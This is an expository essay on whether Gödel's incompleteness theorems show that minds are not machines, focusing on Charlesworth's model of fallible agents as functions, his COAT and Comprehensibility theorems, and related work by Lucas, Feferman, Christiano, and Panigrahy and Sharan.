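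Lucas later replied that a mechanist who proposes a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. Feferman answered that the mechanist can refuse, because the evidence that the mind is a machine may be empirical and may not include a complete description of the machine. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had argued in 1967 that a person may be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. That person couldn't write down their own Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true.

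Being unable to assert some truth about oneself doesn't distinguish minds from machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true and he can't assert it, though everyone else can.

### Mathematicians who make mistakes

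Turing had already drawn a different lesson in 1947, in a remark that Charlesworth quotes: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Turing added that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible. Since no program answers every halting question correctly, an infallible machine has to leave some unanswered. A person can answer those by guessing, but so can a fallible machine.

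Mathematicians make mistakes, even in published proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians widely accepted it, and it helped him become a Fellow of the Royal Society. Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw in 1890, and the theorem remained unproved until 1977. Charlesworth takes this example from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who use it to show that even careful mathematical thought can be inconsistent.

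Kempe's conclusion was true, but his proof relied on a false assumption. The proof exchanges colours in two parts of the map around a region with five neighbours, and assumes that the two exchanges can't interfere with each other. Heawood described a map where they do. Anyone can check that map by hand, so the ordinary axioms of mathematics refute Kempe's assumption. A person who accepted both the axioms and Kempe's proof in 1885 therefore had inconsistent beliefs, and the formal system built from those beliefs proves every statement, including that 4 is prime. Yet nobody concluded that 4 is prime in the eleven years between Kempe's proof and Heawood's discovery.

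Defenders of Gödel's argument usually say that it concerns an idealised mind. According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel accepted that mathematical intuition is fallible. Penrose argues that we may treat an idealised mathematician as consistent because mathematicians who detect an error look for its source and correct it. Feferman asks whether even someone who can correct every error could know with mathematical certainty that they are consistent.

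Martin Davis, in another passage that Charlesworth quotes, lists five great logicians who proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent: Gottlob Frege, Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and J. Barkley Rosser. Their errors are discouraging for Lucas's argument, which requires people to be able to judge which axioms to trust, because these logicians had thought hard about that question.

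### Lucas's reply about inconsistent people

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replies in his 1961 paper that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies", like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argues that people give up a contradiction when they recognise it. If they were inconsistent machines, they would happily affirm both halves of a contradiction and be prepared to say anything.

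People with inconsistent beliefs do not assert everything, but this shows only that their beliefs are not closed under explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. Lucas assumes that an inconsistent machine must output every sentence because its formal system proves every sentence, but the machine's output need not be closed under explosion either. The machine can also contain a procedure for withdrawing one sentence when it detects a conflict. Treating a person's mistakes as malfunctions and ignoring them doesn't help Lucas's argument, because we should then ignore the machine's mistakes too. A model of what people actually say has to include their mistakes.

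Lucas considers a machine with a "stop-rule" that hides its inconsistency. For example, whenever it has proved both a sentence and its negation, it could reject the one with the longer proof. Lucas objects that such a machine would accept one use of modus ponens and refuse another only to avoid a contradiction, and that a person who did this would be irrational. This is a reasonable standard for good argument, but the question was whether a machine could adequately model a human mind, and human minds often apply a rule in one case and not in another. Kaplan and Schubert's example machine, which deletes an older belief when it detects a conflict, is crude, but it behaves more like a person than a formal system does.

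Lucas's further claim that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results is doubtful. Consider a program that works through a list of all programs and accepts, for each program p, the sentence "p never halts". Meanwhile, it runs all these programs a few steps at a time and withdraws the sentence about any that halts. It eventually withdraws every false sentence and keeps every true one. No formal system can prove all the true sentences of this kind and none of the false ones. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running p while searching for a proof that p never halts.

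So the set of sentences this program finally accepts is not the output of any formal system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it in the usual way. For a self-correcting program that can accept any arithmetical sentence, we can still construct a sentence that amounts to "the program never permanently accepts this sentence". But to conclude that this sentence is true, we have to assume that everything the program permanently accepts is true, not just consistent. The drawback of such programs is that an observer usually can't tell which of the sentences they accept today they will later reject.

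Lucas's last argument is that people can, in a sense, decide to be consistent by resolving to eliminate contradictions whenever they appear. But a plan to eliminate contradictions doesn't show that there are none. Lucas wrote in 1976 that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we might have to assume it and still be inconsistent.

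Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took up Putnam's suggestion in *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism* (1998). They argued that nobody can know a system's Gödel sentence is true without already knowing the system is consistent, and that humans can't prove their own consistency. In their view, human brains very probably run inconsistent algorithms that use some kind of paraconsistent logic, and they cited apparent contradictions in Penrose's writings as examples.

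The first objection is the standard one, and it is enough to defeat Lucas's argument. The proposal about paraconsistent logic goes further than necessary, because fragmented memory, a limit on the number of inference steps or a stop-rule would also explain why people who contradict themselves don't believe everything. Answering Lucas requires only that some machine could make inconsistent statements without making every statement.

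### Saying as many true things as possible

Even a machine that never prints a false sentence need not behave like a formal system. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a game in which a program prints as many true sentences as it can without printing a false one. He suspected that most mathematicians would expect a good player to print every logical consequence of what it prints.

Let A be a player and let C be the sentence "A never prints both a sentence and its negation". C can easily be true. For example, if A prints only C and correct sums such as "1 + 1 = 2", then it never prints the negation of anything it has printed.

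Now suppose that A prints every theorem of Peano arithmetic and every consequence of what it prints, and that Peano arithmetic can prove these two facts about A. If A prints C as well, the second incompleteness theorem implies that its output is inconsistent. We can follow the steps:

1. Gödel's method provides a sentence G that Peano arithmetic proves to be equivalent to "A never prints G".
2. Peano arithmetic proves "if C, then G". If A did print G, it would also print "A prints G", because arithmetic can verify the run in which this happened. It would print "A never prints G" too, because that follows from G. C would then be false.
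3. Since A prints C and "if C, then G", it prints G.
4. By the reasoning in step 2, A now prints a sentence and its negation, so C is false.

Leaving out G does not avoid the problem. Suppose A prints only C and the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If those sentences were inconsistent together, Peano arithmetic would prove the negation of C, so A would print both C and its negation. C therefore implies that Peano arithmetic with C as an extra axiom is consistent. The enlarged system proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. Hence Peano arithmetic proves the negation of C, and A prints it.

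Christiano concluded that a good player's output is not closed under logical inference. This is right for players of the kind in the four steps, which can truthfully print C only by leaving out some of what follows from their output. But the result depends on Peano arithmetic being able to prove the closure. Suppose that A goes through the theorems of Peano arithmetic in order and skips any sentence that contradicts one it has already printed. Peano arithmetic can prove C because the skipping rule guarantees it. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, A never skips anything and prints every theorem, including C, so its output is closed under inference.

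The program's output is consistent and closed under inference. The second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule it out, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program never skips a theorem, and so can't prove that the output is closed. The skipping rule is a stop-rule much like those Lucas rejected, and it lets a program make a true and provable statement about its own consistency.

A statement about what an agent says is also much weaker than one about what follows from what it says. *The Unprovability of Consistency* considers a person whose mathematical beliefs form a decidable set that is consistent with Peano arithmetic. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 implies that if this person believes "1 + 1 = 3" doesn't follow from their beliefs in Peano arithmetic, then it does follow. But the closely related claim that they will never say "1 + 1 = 3" can be true, and they can believe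 it without that consequence.

One objection in the online discussion of Christiano's game was that it has no best strategy. For any truthful program A, another program can print everything A prints and also "A doesn't print this sentence". A can't print that sentence without making it false. This rules out a perfect player, but it doesn't give a good player any reason to print all the consequences of its output.

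Another participant asked why the agent shouldn't adopt a stronger formal system. If it is willing to assert that system A is consistent, it could use a system B, made up of A plus that assertion, and get all the consequences as well. Christiano answered that C is about what a program prints, not about a formal system. If we replace the program with one that prints the theorems of B, the old sentence C no longer describes the program that is playing. The new program has its own version of C, which raises the same question.

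The objector then asked why anyone should study this construction rather than countless others. A program that prints sentences can't escape Gödel's theorems, the objector argued, and there was no reason to expect it to produce anything much stronger than existing axiom systems. Christiano's purpose was to test intuitions about what agents believe, including the intuition that an agent should assert everything that follows from its assertions, and he did not defend any particular construction. The objector accepted that a good agent probably wouldn't just list the theorems of a formal system, but still doubted that interpreting an agent's output as logical statements was natural or useful.

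## Treating an agent as a function from inputs to first outputs

Charlesworth's model gives the agent one question at a time and records at most one answer to each. Christiano's players, by contrast, print whatever true sentences they like, so anyone judging them has to interpret an open-ended list. Charlesworth first published the model in 2006, in a specialist mathematical logic journal, and explained it more fully in 2014 and 2016.

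### The definition

In this model an agent is any function from a set of natural numbers to the natural numbers. The set need not include every natural number, so the function may have no value for some inputs. Each input encodes a question, and each output encodes an answer. Numbers are enough because anything a person types or a robot transmits amounts to a finite string of bits, which we can read as a number.

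The definition doesn't require a mind, a brain or rules of inference. It also doesn't require the function to be computable, and most functions of this kind can't be computed by any program. The examples in Charlesworth's 2019 paper show how much the definition covers. A rock that never answers is a function with no values. A person who says "false" when asked whether 18 + 25 = 43 has one wrong value, but all their other values may be right. A team might add two ten-digit numbers correctly and then make a mistake with thousand-digit ones.

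*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim, though it can abstain on any input. The function for such a system can be undefined for some inputs but has no wrong values, whereas the functions for Charlesworth's agents can also have wrong values.

The question of whether the program with code p halts can be coded as the number 2ᵖ × 3. For p = 5 this is 96. To decode 96, we halve it until we reach an odd number, which takes five steps and leaves 3. The number of steps is the program's code, and the 3 marks the question as one about halting. Real programs have much larger codes, but the method is the same.

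### Turning a person into a function

People change their minds, misread questions and give up, so it is not obvious that a function can describe them. Charlesworth (2014) uses a protocol to define a function for a person, a robot or a team. The protocol is based on Turing's picture of someone calculating on a strip of paper divided into squares. Questions form a queue on one side of a marked square, and official outputs form a queue on the other.

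1. The agent takes the next number, n, from the input queue.
2. It receives no further input until it has answered.
3. It works on the question for as long as it likes.
4. When it is ready, it writes n again, followed by a number that codes its answer.
5. The value of the function at n is the first well-formed answer that the agent gives in this way after receiving n for the first time.

Writing n again ties the answer to its question, even if the agent has written other numbers in the meantime.

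An agent can give at most one first answer to each question, so the protocol produces a function with at most one value for each input, however badly the agent behaves. If the agent changes its mind, the first answer stands. If it never answers question n, the function has no value at n. Under the strict rule about input, an agent that is stuck on one question never receives the next, so the function also has no values for the rest of the queue.

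Suppose the agent is asked about program 5 but studies program 6 by mistake. If it then writes "program 5 halts", this counts as its answer, although all its work was on a different program. If it writes "program 6 halts", this is not a well-formed answer to the question, so the model ignores it and uses the next well-formed one. Charlesworth compares this with chess, where a player can make one illegal move and still win, but the model allows any number of badly formed outputs.

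The ban on further input is meant to ensure that the answer is the agent's own work. Charlesworth points out that proofs also have code numbers, and that a proof's number might appear inside a program that another question is about. An agent that received that question before answering the first could copy out the proof. Similarly, chess players may not consult books, the internet or assistants during a game.

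A team can count as one agent. If several people and a computer answer together, they can help each other freely, because nothing they exchange comes from outside the team. But whatever we conclude from their function applies to the whole team, and may not apply to the people without the computer.

The strict rule is unrealistic for people, since nobody can work on a hard problem for years without receiving any other input. Charlesworth later relaxes it for practical applications, allowing the agent to receive anything that doesn't contain a hint or a solution to its problem. This is more sensible, but somebody now has to judge what counts as a hint.

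Neither version of the rule accounts for what the agent learned before the question was asked. If an earlier question contained the proof, the agent may remember it. The same person might therefore give different answers if the questions came in a different order, and the function describes their answers for only one order. A program that restarts from the same state for every question doesn't have this problem. The problem remains for people because the model has no counterpart to the TELL function of Kaplan and Schubert's belief machines, which tracks how each input changes the agent's state.

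### Verdicts and proofs

Let H(p) be the sentence of Peano arithmetic which means that the program with code p halts. A decision about this program is an answer, right or wrong, that a computer can decode as exactly one of H(p) and ¬H(p). A decision system is an agent that answers halting questions only with decisions. It may leave many questions unanswered, and all its answers may be false. Because the model excludes badly formed outputs, any agent counts as a decision system.

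The agent has to choose between H(p) and ¬H(p) within a single question. Charlesworth explains why by considering a simpler design, in which the agent receives one sentence at a time and says whether it is true. An agent that always says "true" would then accept every true sentence about halting, but also every false one, so we couldn't learn from its answers which programs halt. When both sentences are in the same question, the agent can't accept both.

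An agent may also try to prove that its decision is right. Its output is then a list of sentences that ends with the decision, and the earlier sentences are the steps of the attempted proof. A decision without a proof is a list of one sentence. An agent can't announce that a program halts while offering a proof that it doesn't, because the decision is the last line of the proof. Charlesworth describes the proof as bound to the decision.

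| What the agent writes when asked about program p | How the model treats it |
|---|---|
| H(p) alone | A decision without a proof |
| A list that ends in H(p) but has a faulty step | A decision with a failed proof |
| A correct proof of H(p) | A decision with a correct proof |
| A sentence about some other program | Badly formed, so the model ignores it |
| Nothing | The function has no value for this question |

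These categories fit the history of mathematics quite well. Fermat decided correctly, without a published proof, that the search for a counterexample to his theorem never halts. Kempe also decided correctly that a search for a map needing more than four colours never halts, but his proof contained an error.

### The player and the rules

Whether a proof is correct depends on the formal system in which the agent gives it. Charlesworth calls this system F and requires that it include Peano arithmetic and that every arithmetical sentence it proves be true. The second requirement may seem to restate the infallibility assumption, since Gödel's argument also relied on an error-free formal system.

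Charlesworth replies with a comparison to chess. The rules of chess guarantee that no square holds two pieces after a legal move. A player can still try to put a bishop on a square occupied by one of their own pawns, but this illegal attempt doesn't show that anything is wrong with the rules. Similarly, an agent can write down a list of sentences that breaks the rules of F. The list is not a proof in F, so it doesn't affect F's soundness.

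The comparison works because the agent's decisions never become axioms or theorems of F. In the construction Feferman described, the theorems are derived from a machine's outputs, so a single bad output can ruin the whole system. In Charlesworth's model, the system is fixed in advance and is used only to check proofs. A decision with a correct proof is always true, because F proves no false sentences about halting. A decision can also be true when its proof is faulty or missing.

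F doesn't need to have axioms that a computer can recognise. Charlesworth left this open so that the definition wouldn't settle whether a machine can match human mathematicians. If all agents had to give their proofs in one system whose theorems a program can list, that program could search the theorems until it found H(p) or ¬H(p). It would then prove every halting decision that any agent could prove.

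Charlesworth allows F to be a system that has every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. In that system, a true sentence is a one-line proof of itself, so Fermat's bare assertion would count as a correct proof. For "correct proof" to mean roughly what mathematicians mean by it, F must have axioms that people can recognise, as Peano arithmetic and standard set theory do. When we apply the model to people, their proofs can be ordinary mathematical arguments, as long as someone could in principle write them out in F.

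### Five questions about four programs

Suppose an agent answers five halting questions without giving proofs, and all the programs ignore their inputs. This matters because, in Charlesworth's set-up, a program runs on the number that codes the question about it, so a program that read its input might halt under one code and not under another.

| Code | What the program does | The agent's answer | Is it right? |
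|---|---|---|---|
| a | Tries the numbers from 2 to 90 as divisors of 91, and halts if one works | Halts | Yes |
| b | The same program as a, with its internal states listed in a different order | Never halts | No |
| c | Multiplies 7 by 13, and halts if the result is 91 | Halts | Yes |
| d | Searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and halts if it finds one | Never halts | Yes |
| e | Tries the numbers from 2 to 96 as divisors of 97, and halts if one works | Halts | No |

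A program runs forever if its halting condition is never met. The agent is wrong about e because 97 is prime. It has also given opposite answers to the same question about 91, because a and b encode the same program.

To model this agent as a closed set of beliefs, we take the sentences H(a), ¬H(b), H(c), ¬H(d) and H(e), add the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and include everything that follows. H(a) and ¬H(b) are not literally a sentence and its negation, because they mention different numbers. But arithmetic soon supplies a contradiction. Let X be any sentence at all:

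1. H(b). Peano arithmetic proves this, because the program halts after trying 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each of those steps is a simple calculation.
2. ¬H(b). This is the agent's answer about b.
3. H(b) or X. This follows from line 1 by disjunction introduction.
4. X. This follows from lines 2 and 3 by disjunctive syllogism.

The closed set therefore contains every sentence in the language of arithmetic, including "4 is prime" and both H(p) and ¬H(p) for every program p that nobody has asked the agent about.

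The derivation doesn't use the agent's correct answer about a. Whenever a program halts, its run can be turned into a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts, so a single wrong "never halts" is enough to make the closed set contain everything. A wrong "halts" doesn't always have this effect. The one about e does, because Peano arithmetic proves that none of the 95 divisions works. But if the agent says "halts" about a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the answer is false, yet by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic can't refute it.

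Charlesworth's model treats the agent as a function with five values, one for each row of the table. Three are right and two are wrong. The function has no value for any other question, so the model doesn't attribute any belief about 4 to the agent.

Explosion fails at line 3. Line 1 is doubtful as a description of this agent, since it comes from Peano arithmetic and the agent said the opposite. But even if the agent had also asserted H(b), line 3 would not follow. Disjunction introduction takes a sentence in a closed set and adds a longer sentence to that set, but a function has no such set. "H(b) or X" could enter the record only as the agent's answer to some question, and a value for one question never creates a value for another. Nor could "H(b) or X" be the answer to a halting question, because the agent's decision about a program p has to be H(p) or ¬H(p).

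The agent might carry out the derivation itself. Asked about a program that looks for a divisor of 4 between 2 and 3, it could reply "never halts" and support this with a proof that uses ¬H(b) as a premise. In the model, this would count as one more wrong decision, and the proof would fail because ¬H(b) is neither an axiom of F nor provable in F. So an agent can carry its mistakes from one answer to another, but the model doesn't derive further mistakes from the agent's answers.

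### Do the contradictions only disappear from the record?

An obvious objection is that the first-answer rule only hides inconsistency. If an agent contradicts itself and we record only its first answer, the record will look consistent even though the agent isn't.

For conflicts over time, the objection is correct. In Charlesworth's own example, a colleague says that 91 is prime and later says that it is not. If both statements answer the same coded question, the function contains only the first, so the model can't distinguish the colleague from someone who has always maintained that 91 is prime. It also records the mistake and omits the correction, which seems backwards if the colleague learned something in between.

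The record still contains conflicts between differently coded questions, as the answers about a and b show, and there can be many of them. A program with five internal states that we can list in any order may have as many as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 codes. Charlesworth allows for an agent that is right about such a program under one code and wrong under all the others. The agent's function then contains one right answer and up to 119 wrong ones to the same question.

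The answers about b and c also conflict, though b and c are different programs. If 7 times 13 is 91, a search for a divisor of 91 must succeed. The function records both answers but doesn't mark them as incompatible. A modeller can find conflicts like the one between a and b with a routine check of whether one code is a rearrangement of the other. No such check works for different programs in general, because no program can always determine whether two given programs either both halt or both run forever.

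We can also test the objection by dropping the first-answer rule. Suppose we record every answer the agent gives, so that the entry for a contains both "halts" from Monday and "never halts" from Tuesday. The record now contradicts itself about a single coded question. It still contains nothing about whether 4 is prime, because we have not closed it under any rules of inference. So the first-answer rule hides some contradictions, but it isn't what prevents them from spreading.

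The definition of an agent allows conflicting answers at different times if the code of each question includes the date. "Does program a halt?" asked on Monday and the same question asked on Tuesday are then different inputs, and the function can have a different value for each.

In Charlesworth's 2014 article, the first-answer rule mainly ensures that each question has a single answer, so that an agent that changes its answers still counts as a function. Charlesworth doesn't present the rule as the only possibility. The article mentions other ways of applying the theory, and its electronic supplement discusses the question "Must real-world applications emphasize the first official response?" The 2016 article adds a comparison to chess, where a player can't take back a move. The comparison fits a contest, but it fits mathematics less well, because mathematicians are supposed to withdraw their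 mistakes.

Stronger reasons for the first-answer rule concern what counts as answering a question. Imagine an agent that responds to every halting question with "halts" and then, a minute later, "never halts". One of its two answers is always right. If we gave it credit for that, we would have to say that it can solve the halting problem, although it knows nothing about any program. The rule makes the agent commit to one answer, much as putting H(p) and ¬H(p) in one question stops an agent from accepting both.

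Counting only the last answer would also make the agent choose, and it would allow for corrections. But some very simple programs would then give the right answer about whether any given program halts, which no program can do under the first-answer rule. A program like the self-correcting one that caused trouble for Lucas would first answer "never halts" and change this to "halts" if the program in question stopped, so its last answer would always be right. Its first answer would be wrong for every program that halts.

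## Limits that hold even for an agent that errs

No program gives a correct first answer to every halting question, but the usual proof doesn't identify a question that a given imperfect program fails on. Charlesworth proves a lemma that identifies one, without assuming anything about how often the program is right.

### A program that does the opposite

Let P be any program that responds to halting questions with a verdict, right or wrong, or with nothing at all. We use P to build another program, P′ ("P-prime"), which works as follows:

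1. P′ reads the number it receives as input and runs P on that number.
2. If P's verdict is "halts", P′ goes into an endless loop.
3. If P's verdict is "never halts", P′ halts.
4. If P never reaches a verdict, P′ never gets past step 1, so it runs forever.

Suppose P receives the question whether P′ halts. If P′ has the code k, this question is the number 2ᵏ × 3. In Charlesworth's set-up, "P′ halts" means that P′ halts when given this number as input. So P′ runs P on the question about P′, which has three possible results.

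| P's verdict about P′ | What P′ does | How P has done |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Runs forever | Wrong |
| "Never halts" | Halts | Wrong |
| None | Runs forever | Missed the true answer, "never halts" |

P never gives the right answer about P′. P′ receives its own code as input, so it doesn't need to contain that code, and the construction isn't circular. Editing P into P′ is routine, so another program could do it for any P.

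For example, suppose P runs a given program for 1,000 steps, then outputs "halts" if the program has stopped and "never halts" if it hasn't. P is wrong only about programs that stop after step 1,000, and P′ must be one of them. If P′ stopped within 1,000 steps, P would output "halts", and P′ would loop forever instead of stopping. So P′ runs past step 1,000, P outputs "never halts", and P′ then halts.

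Textbook proofs that the halting problem is undecidable use much the same construction, but they also assume that P always answers correctly, and so derive a contradiction from the table. Charlesworth does not make this assumption, and stresses that not even 1% of P's answers need to be correct.

Without the assumption that P is infallible, the lemma still supplies a question that P fails, but it no longer always supplies the answer. If P is infallible, only the last row of the table is possible, so we know that P′ runs forever. If P can err, we have to find out what it outputs about P′, and no program can do this for every P. Suppose P responds to every question by running some program R to the end and then outputting "never halts". P′ then halts if and only if R does, so a program that could always determine which row applies would solve the halting problem.

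### Either no software or a missed question

In 2016 Charlesworth used this reasoning to give a counterpart to Gödel's disjunction that doesn't assume anyone is consistent. The theorem is called COAT, for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth". For any agent, at least one of these statements is true:

- No software can reproduce the agent's input-output behaviour.
- There is a halting question, about a program with a specific code, for which the agent cannot choose the true answer.

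If some software does reproduce the agent, we can also compute such a question from the software's code.

If a program P reproduces the agent, then the agent responds to the question about P′ as P does. By the lemma, it therefore gives either a wrong verdict or none.

Charlesworth shows that the theorem would fail under a simpler design in which the agent receives one sentence at a time and says whether it is true. The claim would then be that either no software reproduces the agent or there is a true sentence about halting that the agent doesn't accept.

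We might try to prove the claim by contradiction. Suppose both halves of it are false. Then some software reproduces the agent and accepts every true sentence about halting. To find out whether a program halts, we give the software one sentence saying that it halts and another saying that it doesn't, and see which one the software accepts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

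The mistake is assuming that the software accepts only one of the two sentences. An agent that calls every sentence true accepts both. A one-line program reproduces this agent and accepts every true sentence, so it is a counterexample to the claim as well as to the proof. We can't repair the argument by having the software prove its answers and then checking the proofs, because Charlesworth's agents need not give proofs, and their formal system need not have a mechanical way of checking proofs.

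Putting both sentences into one question solves the problem, because whichever one the agent chooses about its own P′ is wrong.

### What the theorem adds for an agent that errs

Charlesworth says that the proof follows easily from the undecidability of the halting problem and needs no new results in computability theory. The either-or restates that undecidability result, because "If software reproduces an agent, the agent misses some halting question" means that no program answers every halting question correctly. The rule for computing a missed question also uses the lemma, which is the textbook construction without its last step.

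Charlesworth claims the theorem is new because it applies to fallible agents. By contrast, in a general form of Gödel's theorem due to Kleene, every conclusion that a program never halts must be true and must come with a justification that a program can check. Charlesworth also points out that Turing and Feferman discussed the assumption of infallibility but did not suggest that a theorem of this kind could avoid it.

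But if an agent is known to have made a mistake about halting, we don't need a theorem to show that it misses a question. A program that halts only if it finds a divisor of 97 between 2 and 96 will run forever, because 97 is prime. An agent that says the program halts has failed to choose the true answer. An agent that leaves a question unanswered also misses it. Charlesworth's own examples include a rock and a comatose person, and both miss every question.

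The limit would remain even if we corrected every error we know about, so the theorem adds something to the ordinary observation that fallible agents make mistakes. Suppose we add the right answers about 97 and about P′ to the program P. The corrected program, P₂, has its own P₂′, and fails on that. Panigrahy and Sharan make a similar point about AI systems that never make false claims. When such a system is trained on the problem that defeated it, they argue, there is a new problem that defeats the improved system.

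This limit holds only if a program's first answer is the one that counts. If its last answer counts instead, the limit doesn't apply to the self-correcting program, whose last answers are always right. That program's first answer about its own P′ is "never halts", so P′ halts. The program then detects that P′ has halted and corrects its answer.

### An agent with finitely many answers

An actual person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so a program can reproduce those answers with a lookup table that lists each question beside the person's answer. The person also leaves infinitely many halting questions unanswered. Both facts hold for every actual person, whether or not minds work like computers.

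Charlesworth says that the number of decisions an agent makes may be "any finite number, including zero". The article treats this as an advantage over Gödel's phrase "infinitely surpasses", which suggests that people can reason about infinitely many truths. In a note to the 2019 paper, Charlesworth adds that the question of self-understanding is interesting only for an entity with a high level of human cognition. This condition excludes a rock, but it doesn't exclude every agent that gives finitely many answers, since even the ablest mathematician gives only finitely many.

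To get an informative result about a person, we would have to consider the answers they would give to every possible question, with unlimited time and memory. This allows for mistakes but is still a large idealisation, and Charlesworth's main complaint about Gödel's argument was that it doesn't apply to actual people.

The first half of the theorem also doesn't describe a special power. An agent that answers every halting question by tossing a coin knows nothing about any program, yet the probability that any program reproduces all its answers is 0, because there are far more possible sequences of tosses than there are programs.

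Charlesworth suggests that the theorem constrains rational credences. Since at least one of its two halves must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to at least 1. But anyone who applies the theorem to an actual person should already be certain that this person misses a halting question, so the constraint is satisfied whatever credence they give to the claim that no software can reproduce the person.

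A time limit gives a result that doesn't rely on infinitely many questions. Panigrahy and Sharan ask whether a program halts within T steps, for any number T, such as a billion. They construct a program that runs the AI system on the question of whether this same program halts within T steps. If the system answers no, the program halts at once, and otherwise it never halts. A yes is therefore wrong, and so is a no given at least a few steps before the limit, because the program then halts in time. A system that never makes false claims must say "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

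Panigrahy and Sharan state this only for systems that never err, but the construction also defeats systems that can err. If the system answers yes, the program never halts, so that answer is also wrong. The construction is the diagonal lemma with a time limit, and it applies to real machines. No program can always predict what other programs will do in a billion steps while using far fewer than a billion steps itself.

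### "Cannot" and "does not"

The proof establishes that the agent does not give the true answer to a certain question, but not that the agent lacked the ability to give it, even though the theorem is stated with the word "cannot". The theorem treats the agent as a fixed function, so the agent's answer to each question is already set.

Charlesworth writes that it is impossible, "not just highly unlikely", for the agent to have full mastery of the truth in question. One example is an AI system that uses pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called a seed. Charlesworth says this system has zero probability of answering correctly. That is right for a single seed, but a different seed gives a different function, which has its own P′ and may well answer the original question correctly.

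A team that answers as one agent shows the same thing. Suppose a program P reproduces the team's answers, and P′ uses P to do the opposite of whatever the team says P′ will do. If the team says that P′ halts, P′ runs forever. A member who answers separately can correctly say that P′ never halts, because P′ reverses only the team's answer. The member may have known just as much when answering with the team.

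For systems that use real randomness, we can ask about probabilities instead. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it gives a verdict with some probability, the probability that the verdict is true is within 0.25 of that number. For example, if a program is certain to halt, a calibrated system may still say up to a quarter of the time that the program doesn't halt. They prove that for every calibrated system that always finishes its run, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. This limit applies to a system that errs by chance, but only because calibration restricts how often it can err.

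### The same question in another form

P is in a similar position to someone who has to announce in advance what a contrary friend will do. If the friend always does the opposite of the announcement, every announcement is false, however well the speaker knows the friend. But the speaker could write down the correct prediction and seal it in an envelope.

A program can do something similar. Let Q be a program that ignores its input and runs P′ on 2ᵏ × 3, the number that codes the question about P′. Q halts if and only if P′ halts on that number, so the two questions have the same answer. But Q has a different code, and P's answer to the question about Q doesn't affect what Q does, so P can be right about Q.

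P can use a standard technique to compute its own code, and from that the codes of P′ and Q. When P receives the question about Q, it can run a copy of itself on the question about P′ and give the opposite verdict. As long as P gives some verdict about P′, this makes it wrong about P′ and right about Q.

The theorem refers to a "specific" halting problem, meaning one that uses a particular code, because Charlesworth recognises that a fallible agent's answers can vary with the code. Charlesworth also accepts that the agent might say "true" if it were given the missed truth without its negation. The claim is only that the agent can't choose this truth when offered both, which Charlesworth calls a limit on the agent's mastery of that truth.

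That is a reasonable use of "mastery", but Charlesworth's 2019 paper also describes the missed truth as a blind spot for a fact about the agent itself, and infers that no agent can fully comprehend itself. The program that is right about Q makes this inference doubtful. It correctly predicts its own verdict about P′ and what P′ will do as a result. It fails only when it has to report this in reply to the one question whose answer P′ reverses.

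### The Comprehensibility Theorem

An earlier theorem of Charlesworth's directly concerns one agent's understanding of a program. The 2014 article introduces it with a game called CHESS, short for "CHEcking the Stopping of Software". Two players receive the same program and decide, without help, whether it halts. A player wins by deciding correctly when the other decides incorrectly. If one player doesn't respond, the other can still win by giving the correct decision, a proof of it, and a proof that the unresponsive player will never decide correctly.

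Let A be any agent and let S be a program that gives verdicts on halting questions. As before, the proofs are in a system F that proves no false sentences of arithmetic. According to Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about how S performs, then A can prove that S loses to it on some question. The hypothesis has four parts:

1. For every program P, A can prove that S makes no mistake about P, or prove that it does. Silence doesn't count as a mistake.
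2. For every program P, if F can prove which verdict S gives about P, assuming it gives one, then A can supply such a proof.
3. A can prove that S never outputs anything except verdicts on the questions it receives.
4. For every program P, A can draw the relevant conclusions about S and P that follow from these results and some extra axioms in at most three uses of modus ponens.

The extra axioms are true statements that come from the diagonal lemma. If S outputs only verdicts, they include the following facts about S′, the program that does the opposite of what S says:

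- Any verdict that S gives about S′ is wrong.
- If S makes no mistake about S′, then S′ never halts.
- If S makes a mistake about S′, then S gives a verdict about S′.
- If S makes a mistake about S′ by saying "never halts", then S′ halts.
- If S makes a mistake about S′ by saying "halts", then S′ never halts.

A wins on the question about S′. By part 3, A can prove that S outputs only verdicts, so by the first axiom it can prove that S will never be right about S′. A also has to prove the right answer. By part 1, A can prove either that S makes no mistake about S′ or that S does make one. If S makes no mistake, the second axiom implies that S′ never halts.

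If S makes a mistake, the third axiom implies that S gives a verdict. A run that ends in a verdict is finite, so F can prove what the verdict is, and by part 2 so can A. The fourth or fifth axiom then gives A the opposite answer, which is the right one. Each of these deductions uses modus ponens at most three times.

The theorem allows A to be wrong about everything that doesn't concern S. But much of the result comes directly from the axioms, because S's failure on S′ is already assumed in the first one. Charlesworth defends this by comparison with Peano arithmetic, where nobody has to derive induction from something simpler. Assuming the failure is fair as far as rigour is concerned, but it means that A doesn't discover the limit for itself.

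### Two easy opponents

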